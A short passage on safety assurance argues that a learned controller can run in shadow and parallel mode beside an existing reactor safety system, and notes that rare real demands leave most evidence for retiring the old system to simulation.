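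The objection has less force when a learned controller (B) joins a conventional safety system (A) that already works. A reactor can fall back on A, whereas a new robot taxi has only its own monitors. If B runs in shadow mode and then in parallel with A, every real demand tests B while A still protects the plant, and the people living nearby face no greater risk of a missed trip than before. However, at one demand a year, a single reactor would need centuries to show even a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻² for B, so nearly all the evidence for switching A off would still have to come from simulation.
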